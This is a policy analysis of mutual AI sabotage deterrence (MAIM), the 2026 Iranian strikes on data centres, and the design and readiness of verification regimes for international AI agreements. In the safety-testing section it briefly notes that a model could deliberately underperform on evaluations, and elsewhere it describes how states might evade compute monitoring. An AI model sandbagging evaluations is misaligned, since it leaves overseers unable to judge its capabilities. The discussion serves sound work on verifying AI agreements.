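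The military hardware in the last row of the table is probably the best sign of an attempt to disarm a nuclear power. The vast numbers of interceptors in Pimpale's scenario would be much harder to pass off as commercial than a data centre. They would appear later, leaving a rival less time to respond, but they would be evidence that a state was preparing to use its AI lead, not just that it had one.

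## Sabotage as a deterrent to racing

A government that can't tell what a rival intends to do with its AI might try to stop the rival from finishing a dangerous system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the threat of sabotage could discourage states from racing. This arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

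### A prediction and a policy

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this because a rival that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone could die. They think such projects are easier to damage than to protect, so a government that foresaw the sabotage would not start one.

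They also recommend MAIM as a policy, because without preparation governments might attack too early or start a war by accident. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the paper, lists several stabilising measures. Governments would tell each other what steps they might take, from covert interference up to physical attacks, so that a rival could recognise a small step as a warning and back down. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of the centres to tell an ordinary project from a dangerous one.

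*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads and China attempts the sabotage. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks caused such a delay, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

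These estimates multiply to about 25%, which Delaney gives as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. By these definitions, that chance should be at least 42%, because the first two estimates already include a six-month delay. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. The remaining 17% is the chance that China attacks and the United States carries on, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

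Someone could consider MAIM likely but undesirable. Delaney points out that its value depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help make AI safe, and whether a future shared with China is better than one the United States dominates.

### Whether a rival would recognise the threat in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could get a decisive advantage, since the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a small lead could suddenly become a large one if AI systems took over AI research completely. They call this an intelligence recursion and note that most of the leading companies are planning for it.

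That is a good reason for a government to worry, but MAIM also requires it to believe the danger is real enough to justify an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. He expects progress to come in many uneven steps, with no single moment when a state could seize control. OpenAI's pretraining has accelerated sharply since early 2026, which makes that assumption less safe. Hendrycks and Khoja think we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones.

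Even a government that took the threat seriously would have to detect it in time to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard reliable observation is. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that an intelligence recursion might happen too fast for anyone to identify and respond to it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years.

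Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line, an act that would bring on sabotage, is fully automated AI research. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and its share of the research could grow until people contribute almost nothing, with no particular day on which the line was crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

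The comparison only partly supports the argument. After a nationwide power cut, a government knows that something has happened and the ambiguity is about how it will respond, whereas with automated research, a rival may not know that anything has happened.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would itself persuade states to accept inspection. MIRI calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it can't detect without inspectors. It could threaten something else, such as the rival's wider economy, but that is close to blackmail. MIRI prefers an earlier red line, for instance on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. An earlier line would be easier to monitor but would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

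### What sabotage could and could not destroy

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is currently vulnerable. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, on laboratories with lax security, and on a fragile chip supply chain. Protecting all of this would take considerable time and effort and make a state less competitive.

MIRI replies that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, but both usually continue at a slower pace.

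Physical attacks face a similar limit while a country keeps adding chips. In Gan's model of a pause, each state's compute doubles every six months. If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips but new ones kept arriving on schedule, the country would have as many chips as before the attack in about five and a half months. After a year, it would have 78% of the compute it would otherwise have had. It could also give all the surviving chips to its most important project. If that project had been using a fifth of the country's compute, it would still have half of what it had before.

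A war might stop new chips from arriving, which would make the damage last much longer. But most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so cutting off the supply would involve more countries and make a wider war more likely. Sabotage also becomes harder if developers learn to train a model across many smaller sites, because an attacker has to find and disable more of them.

A trained model is a file that can be copied. Destroying the data centre that produced it achieves little if copies exist elsewhere, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Sabotage therefore has to come early, when there is the least evidence of what the system will be able to do. Sabotage also can't erase what the researchers have learned.

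A delay could still be enough in a close race. If China were three months behind and sabotage delayed the United States by six, it would lose its lead. For a country years behind, such as Russia, six months would make almost no difference. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. China would also have to stop its own project if it wanted the United States to accept the result. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself.

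### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iran showed how easily a state could damage commercial data centres. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage there to debris from a downed drone.

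Iran said it deliberately targeted the Bahrain site. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the purpose was to find out how such sites helped enemy forces and spies. A drone strike would reveal little about how a site is used, so this was probably more a justification than the real purpose. The US military uses AWS, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations.

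The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires damaged them further. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that such sites have guards, fences and cameras meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that if one fails, another can take over, but the attacks knocked out two of the three in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services failed.

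Iran struck again later in March and in early April, and Amazon estimated that repairs would take several months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). In September the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran also threatened, but did not attack, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates belonging to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project.

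Cheap drones can therefore put a large data centre out of action for more than half a year, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. But these attacks did not test whether sabotage can stop an AI programme. The known losses were to cloud customers, not to a frontier training run. Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026, far more than it lost in the Gulf. Anthropic, which trains models in Amazon's American data centres, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, within days of the last reported strike.

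A model would probably fare much as the customers' data did. Customers with copies elsewhere could move to another region, while those whose only copy was in the affected zone lost it. A laboratory with copies of its weights on two continents could also move to another region.

The attacks on data centres are also weak evidence about whether China would dare to attack American ones. Iran was already at war with the United States, and the data centres it hit were in small countries without nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on one in Indiana would start a war with a country that could destroy China.

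### Whether the threat would deter or provoke

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that MAIM gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it would lose the project whether it halted voluntarily or was sabotaged by a rival, so it might as well carry on.

Suppose a government values a successful bid for dominance at 1,000, and an attempt costs 50. If sabotage only prevents success, the government should still try unless sabotage is at least 95% likely to work. If a failed attempt also caused 1,000 in damage to the rest of the country, a 48% chance of failure would be enough to deter it. MIRI describes this as the difference between denial, which makes an act fail, and punishment, which makes it painful. MAIM begins with denial but would probably have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

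Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also propose aiming the threat at especially dangerous methods, above all automated research, rather than at AI in general. A state that respected the limit could then keep its ordinary AI industry, which it would risk losing if it crossed the line.

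The RAND critics also doubt that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack. Each country would watch the other with near-paranoia for signs that it was crossing a threshold that nobody can define. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

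Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They are partly right, because a state that fears a rival's future power has a motive to attack with or without MAIM. But the measures that would reduce tension, such as inspection and regular talks, would help without any threat of sabotage. The threat is worth adding only if it makes states accept those measures sooner, and there is no evidence yet that it would.

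Hendrycks and Khoja also contradict themselves about warnings. They say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur, but also that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A warning works only if the recipient knows it is one and who sent it. An American laboratory that lost a training run to an unexplained fault might blame its own engineers, or the wrong country.

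### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two work very differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The rival's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project |
| When it carries out the threat | After the rival attacks | Before the rival succeeds |
| The red line | A nuclear attack, which is hard to miss | Automated AI research, which may begin gradually and in secret |
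| What has to stay vulnerable | Both populations | Both countries' AI projects |
| The effect of waiting | Retaliation is still possible | Sabotage may no longer be possible |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A state with second-strike capability can wait out a doubtful warning because its submarines would survive an attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits for certainty may find that its rival has already finished building its AI. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

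Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM aims to stop a capability, not to retaliate, and say critics are wrong to judge it by nuclear standards. In September 2025 they compared it instead to American efforts to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, which they call preemption, although most of those efforts were preventive. This comparison is better but not reassuring. Iran had kept enriching uranium for years under the threat of attack, and five months after Hendrycks and Khoja made the comparison, the United States and Israel were bombing it again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

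The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is one encouraging precedent for mutual vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with AI projects, which would have to stay vulnerable to sabotage. The treaty lasted for 30 years, until the United States withdrew so that it could build missile defences.

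### Compliance or concealment

MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable to sabotage by rival states, but their owners also have to keep out thieves, terrorists and hostile states that have no interest in superintelligence. A data centre that is secure against all of these may also be secure against a rival's sabotage. Delaney says that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disable them without bombs. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

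American advice mostly favours protecting AI infrastructure from disruption. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls uninterrupted compute a national security priority, and ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. Since the Iranian strikes, the Emirates have considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

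Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy defences combined with a refusal to negotiate as confirmation of a rival's hostile intent. Since March 2026, however, any data centre owner has had an innocent reason to build such defences. A government that mistook ordinary caution for a bid for dominance could attack a project that posed no threat.

Past attacks on weapons programmes also suggest that sabotage encourages concealment. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq moved its nuclear work into secret plants. An AI project would be harder to hide while it needed a huge data centre, but hiding it would become easier as better algorithms reduced the computing power it required. Concealment makes a mistaken attack more likely.

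Mazarr proposes resilience instead. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, try not to fall far behind, and disperse and protect their data centres so that no first strike could succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to be able to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. They propose making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter a rival's new weapons.

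Making data centres resilient to sabotage removes much of the temptation to strike first, but dispersing and concealing them also makes them harder for treaty inspectors to find. A rival that still feared a decisive defeat could no longer use sabotage, its least violent way of preventing one, and might consider a larger attack. Supporters of resilience don't discuss these drawbacks enough.

Whether the threat of sabotage produces compliance therefore depends on how well a state could hide its project. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 and complying with a limit at 0. An open project costs 20 and has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage, so on average it loses 10. A hidden project costs 50 but has a 60% chance of surviving, so on average it gains 10, and the government chooses to hide. If inspectors could cut that chance to 40%, a hidden project would also lose 10 on average, and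 the government would do best to comply. But if the government valued dominance at 1,000, hiding would be better than complying unless the chance of surviving were below 5%.

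## Methods for verifying an AI agreement

A hidden AI project is less attractive when a rival is likely to find it and respond by sabotaging it or abandoning a treaty. Satellites and spies can find large data centres but reveal little about the work inside them. An agreement that limits AI training would therefore depend on cooperative verification, in which each state helps the other check that it is complying.

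### What inspectors would check

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart organised *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* around three questions: where a state's AI chips are and how many it has, whether it has used any of them for a training run above the agreed limit, and whether the results of its safety tests are genuine. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also covers how a state uses a model after training it, which is much harder to check.

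Compute is easier to check than software because it is physical. A chip can be in only one place, few companies make advanced ones, and large numbers of them need a big building and a lot of power. By contrast, anyone with access to a model can copy it, and a researcher who knows a training method can take that knowledge to another country. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI cannot run without chips, so control over chips should stay useful even if training methods change. It also notes that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover gaming chips too.

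Safety tests are the hardest of the three to verify. The owner could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or a model could deliberately perform below its ability. Secure hardware can help confirm that the tested and deployed models are identical, but it doesn't improve the test. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, warns that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A limit on compute avoids this problem, but it relies on the size of a training run as a rough measure of how dangerous the model is.

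### From declaring chips to repeating the work

Each state would begin by declaring the serial numbers and locations of its AI chips. Its rival would compare the list with manufacturers' sales records and satellite images. This step needs access only to documents, and it catches a state that leaves out a large data centre or chips it is known to have bought, but it misses chips that the state smuggled in or made secretly.

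Inspectors would then visit the declared sites to count the chips, look for tampering, attach seals and install cameras. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the 100,000 chips at a site were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding a gap. MIRI thinks these visits could start almost immediately, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties. The visits can reveal that a state has moved declared chips to a secret site, but they don't show what the remaining chips are doing. The owner must also let foreign officials into its most valuable buildings. The visits may have to include small sites too, because Scher and Thiergart point out that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

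Inspectors need a record of the work the chips do. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, describes devices called network taps that read the data entering and leaving a group of chips and turn it into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data and a list of the jobs it says it ran.

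This log reveals whether an owner has later rewritten the records, but not whether the owner described the jobs truthfully in the first place. It also doesn't record data that leaves by another route, such as a hidden radio transmitter. Detecting that would require guards and sensors. The inspecting state would also need to install its own devices in its rival's data centre.

The inspecting state tests the descriptions by picking hashes at random and asking for the data behind them. The owner sends the data to an isolated room in its own data centre, where each state has a computer that repeats the job. If the results match the record, the computers check whether the agreement allowed the job. Only the outcome of these checks leaves the room. This would catch an owner who described a training run as ordinary customer service. But the inspecting state's computer has to handle real models and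 customer data, and the software has to produce exactly the same result each time, which AI software often doesn't.

Random checks are much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Suppose the inspecting state repeats one job in 10,000. If a forbidden training run involves 100,000 jobs, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it involves 11,000, the chance is about 67%, roughly what was needed to deter cheating in the earlier example, where the gain was 10 and the penalty was 5. If a violation involves only 300 jobs, the chance is 3%.

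Inspectors would also calculate what share of the chips' time the verified jobs account for. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^27 operations needs about 350 million chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified jobs accounted for 98% of them, the other 4.3 million would be enough for a secret run of about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That run would be harmless under a limit of 10^27 operations but a serious violation under a limit of 10^24.

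Some checks will fail even if nobody cheats. An owner who can't produce data matching a hash has clearly failed the check, but if a repeated job gives a different result, the owner could have lied or a machine could be faulty. If the two states' computers give different results, no verdict is released, and investigators would need more access to equipment and staff than a routine check requires to find out why.

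Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if its members treat every technical fault as cheating, and that deterrence will weaken if a cheater can blame a fault. Suppose honest faults cause an average of 100 mismatches a year. The total would typically vary by about 10 from year to year, so 160 would be strong evidence that something had changed, but five extra mismatches would go unnoticed. The states would therefore have to jointly measure the normal rate before relying on the system, and agree on how an investigation would end.

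### Locating chips and protecting secrets

A chip could also report its own location, which would reduce the need for visits. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Answers to several servers narrow the area further. A cheater can delay an answer but can't make the signal travel faster.

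The weakness of this method is that it identifies each chip by a secret key stored on the chip. If the owner extracted the key, another device near Frankfurt could answer while the real chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think location checks would probably need better protection against tampering than chips have now. The checks might reveal only a chip's general location, though, which is much less useful than a street address to a government planning an air strike.

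Privacy-preserving computation is meant to let a state prove that it followed a rule without revealing its data. Some leading AI chips already offer a version called confidential computing, which runs approved code on data that neither side can see. Harack and colleagues propose combining this with a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. The data's owner would submit it there in encrypted form, and the centre would release only the result of the check. Their alternative uses new network equipment to record the data traffic instead of relying on security features in the AI chips.

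Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts, and even an electron microscope may not reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, each state therefore trusts only its own computer. Optical splitters, which are little more than strands of glass fused together, send identical data to both computers, and either state can inspect the glass.

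Such methods would protect a model much better than they would protect ideas. Suppose the inspecting state's computer secretly leaked 1,000 bits a second. Copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years, but copying a page of notes on a better training method would take less than half a minute. Cankaya's design has several defences against such leaks, but to protect ideas they would have to stop even slow ones.

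Transparency would therefore pose less of a security risk, though inspectors would still learn where the data centres are and how they are guarded. These methods would let a state detect more for a given amount of exposure, which is the ratio that matters for Coe and Vaynman. Harack and colleagues also suggest an easier precaution that governments could take now, keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections expose less.

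### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could already verify many AI agreements, but not limits on what data centres compute. They thought a few years of serious effort could make those limits verifiable. The table gives their estimates for six kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
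| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

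These estimates are less optimistic than they look, because Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can split training between distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to govern even that work. Algorithms have improved quickly since then, so at least the second assumption was sensible. However, the estimates are optimistic about politics, since they depend on governments making a serious effort.

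How soon an agreement could be verified depends heavily on the equipment used. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might need only months to design and install monitoring devices outside the chips, but that new security features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research first, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology. A government that signed an agreement today would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than one that could wait for the technology.

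*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), proposes six largely independent layers of checks so that an agreement doesn't depend on any one of them. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation, six fully independent layers would together have an 88% chance. That chance would be much lower if the cheater used hidden chips, because the devices in declared data centres can't monitor them.

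In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported a test of one such device, a sensor clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), total power use is too crude a measure to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson instead recorded the detailed pattern of the current during permitted work and looked for departures from it.

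The sensor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The sensor would therefore be more useful for choosing which jobs to repeat than for deciding when to send inspectors.

Kimpson also found that the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training when 90 seconds of training had slipped into the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set its alarm level. The monitor gave no sign of the fault, and a test with undisguised training would not have exposed it. Kimpson didn't test a cheater who adapted to the sensor, and the monitored model was tiny compared with a frontier system.

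A simpler method limits how much data groups of chips can exchange. Training usually requires machines to share large updates constantly, while machines that answer customers' questions can mostly work alone. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the difference on four chips in two machines. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering questions did. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut the total data sent by about 99%, but its bursts of data still set off the alarm.

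In that experiment, the monitoring software ran on the owner's own machines, so the owner could easily have falsified the results. A real system would need hardware that the owner couldn't control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also didn't test reinforcement learning, which mostly involves running a model, with only a little conventional training. This is a serious gap, given how much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

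Larger trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's pilot system for repeating declared work on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and will publish its failures as well as its successes. The article reports no results from either project. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would hash all of a data centre's traffic, but it is still only a design. Cankaya's *Research Note* on network taps says nobody yet knows whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. None of these projects has shown that the complete procedure works in a frontier data centre.

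### The request from AI developers' staff

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They described a trust dilemma in which companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

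The signatories were individuals, not companies, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had talked with the White House about building the tools so the government could use them later if needed. The request doesn't mention verification. Amodo interprets it as a reason to fund verification technology, which is plausible, though the firm would benefit from the funding.

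The think tank IFP found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. It recommended that the government's AI testing centre and industry jointly develop verification tools and build a data centre where outsiders could check everything. It also recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The same report called for tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, and China might struggle to see those controls as part of a cooperative plan.

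### Who would carry out the inspections

Every verification design needs somebody with the authority to enter a data centre. The main proposals differ on who would have that authority and what would trigger an investigation.

| | Bilateral inspection on the START model | Uppsala proposal | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Officials of the rival state | Permanent staff of a new international body | Auditors from both states |
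| What starts a closer look | The rival chooses a site, within an annual quota | An automatic alarm, a state's request or a routine schedule | Continuous monitoring of licensed data centres |

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A similar quota would suit a treaty between the United States and China, because two governments can negotiate it directly and each trusts its own officials. But either government could easily suspend the inspections, as Russia did under New START, because no neutral body would continue them.

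*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a proposal from Uppsala University, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution provided the inspectors 47% of the time. Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run constantly.

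One proposal is for a new organisation that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An automatic alarm could start an inspection without any state having to accuse another. According to the proposal, states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector. Such an alarm would therefore matter for a small country that depended on American or Chinese technology and suspected its supplier of cheating.

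An automatic trigger would also help two superpowers, because an inspection would no longer be a diplomatic insult. But someone has to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. An alarm as sensitive as Kimpson's would lead to constant inspections, while a much less sensitive one might miss a small secret project. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect difficulty recruiting inspectors. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

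The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, goes much further than inspecting existing sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move almost all of them into licensed data centres that both could audit. The plan's contributors expect the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. The governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capability instead of freezing it permanently. This could make the agreement last longer, since both would keep getting some benefits that they would lose by cheating.

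Inspectors from an international institution would probably be better once many countries had joined, but creating one takes time. The US and China could begin with bilateral visits and hand routine monitoring to the institution later. They would still need help from states that make chips or host foreign data centres, even if those states had no part in the original agreement.

### Chips and uses that could escape

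Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply only about 95%. If China has the equivalent of 2 million H100s, it would have 30,000 hidden chips under the first estimate and 100,000 under the second. By Parshall's estimate, 30,000 chips could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 16 months, and 100,000 could do so in about five months.

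The hidden chips would also become more useful as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, 30,000 chips could do the work of more than 7 million after five years. If the governments slowed the improvement to 30% a year, the same chips would do the work of about 110,000. The Plan A team calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on keeping algorithmic progress slow, and the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that much uncertainty remains.

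Governments could also try to restrict research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new methods of developing AI could weaken it. They also concede that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

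*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes detecting forbidden research by having inspectors review the code for training runs and having software scan everything people ask AI systems. These checks would expose far more than counting chips does, but they might still miss improvements in training data, which accounted for most of the recent gains in Patel and Han's experiments.

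Closer supervision of research could make cheating easier. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked what would happen if the United States and China each permanently placed officials in the other's laboratories. If researchers in either country then found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn it, and each could use it secretly on a small number of chips.

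According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for forbidden work, such as planning a cyberattack. The chips, the model and the pattern of computing could all look normal, so only the content of the work would reveal the violation. A cyberattack might also take just a few hundred computing jobs, which random checks would probably miss. Inspectors have a much better chance of enforcing a ban on large training runs than a ban on particular military uses.

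### After inspectors find a violation

Investigating a suspected violation uses up part of the response window. In the earlier example with a 15% monthly chance of detection, a window of 7.1 months gave inspectors a 68% chance of catching a breakout in time. If they needed three months to rule out a technical fault, they would have to detect the breakout within 4.1 months, and the chance would fall to 49%, which is too low to deter cheating in the example. An agreement should therefore set deadlines for an investigation and specify what happens if the owner refuses access.

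One advantage of cooperative checks over spying is that a state can publicly accuse its rival without exposing a secret source. If the rival can't produce data that matches a hash both states have stored, the accuser can publish that failure. The rival might blame a broken machine, and other countries would have to decide whether to believe it.

States could also build some of the enforcement into the hardware. For example, chips might need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so that a state caught cheating would lose the use of its declared chips without anyone attacking it. Hidden chips would need no licence, so this penalty would fall on the state's ordinary AI industry while its secret project continued. Whoever controlled the licences could also switch off a rival's AI industry during an unrelated dispute, so Harack and colleagues treat the location of a licensing system as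 a political choice that could decide whether states accept the agreement.
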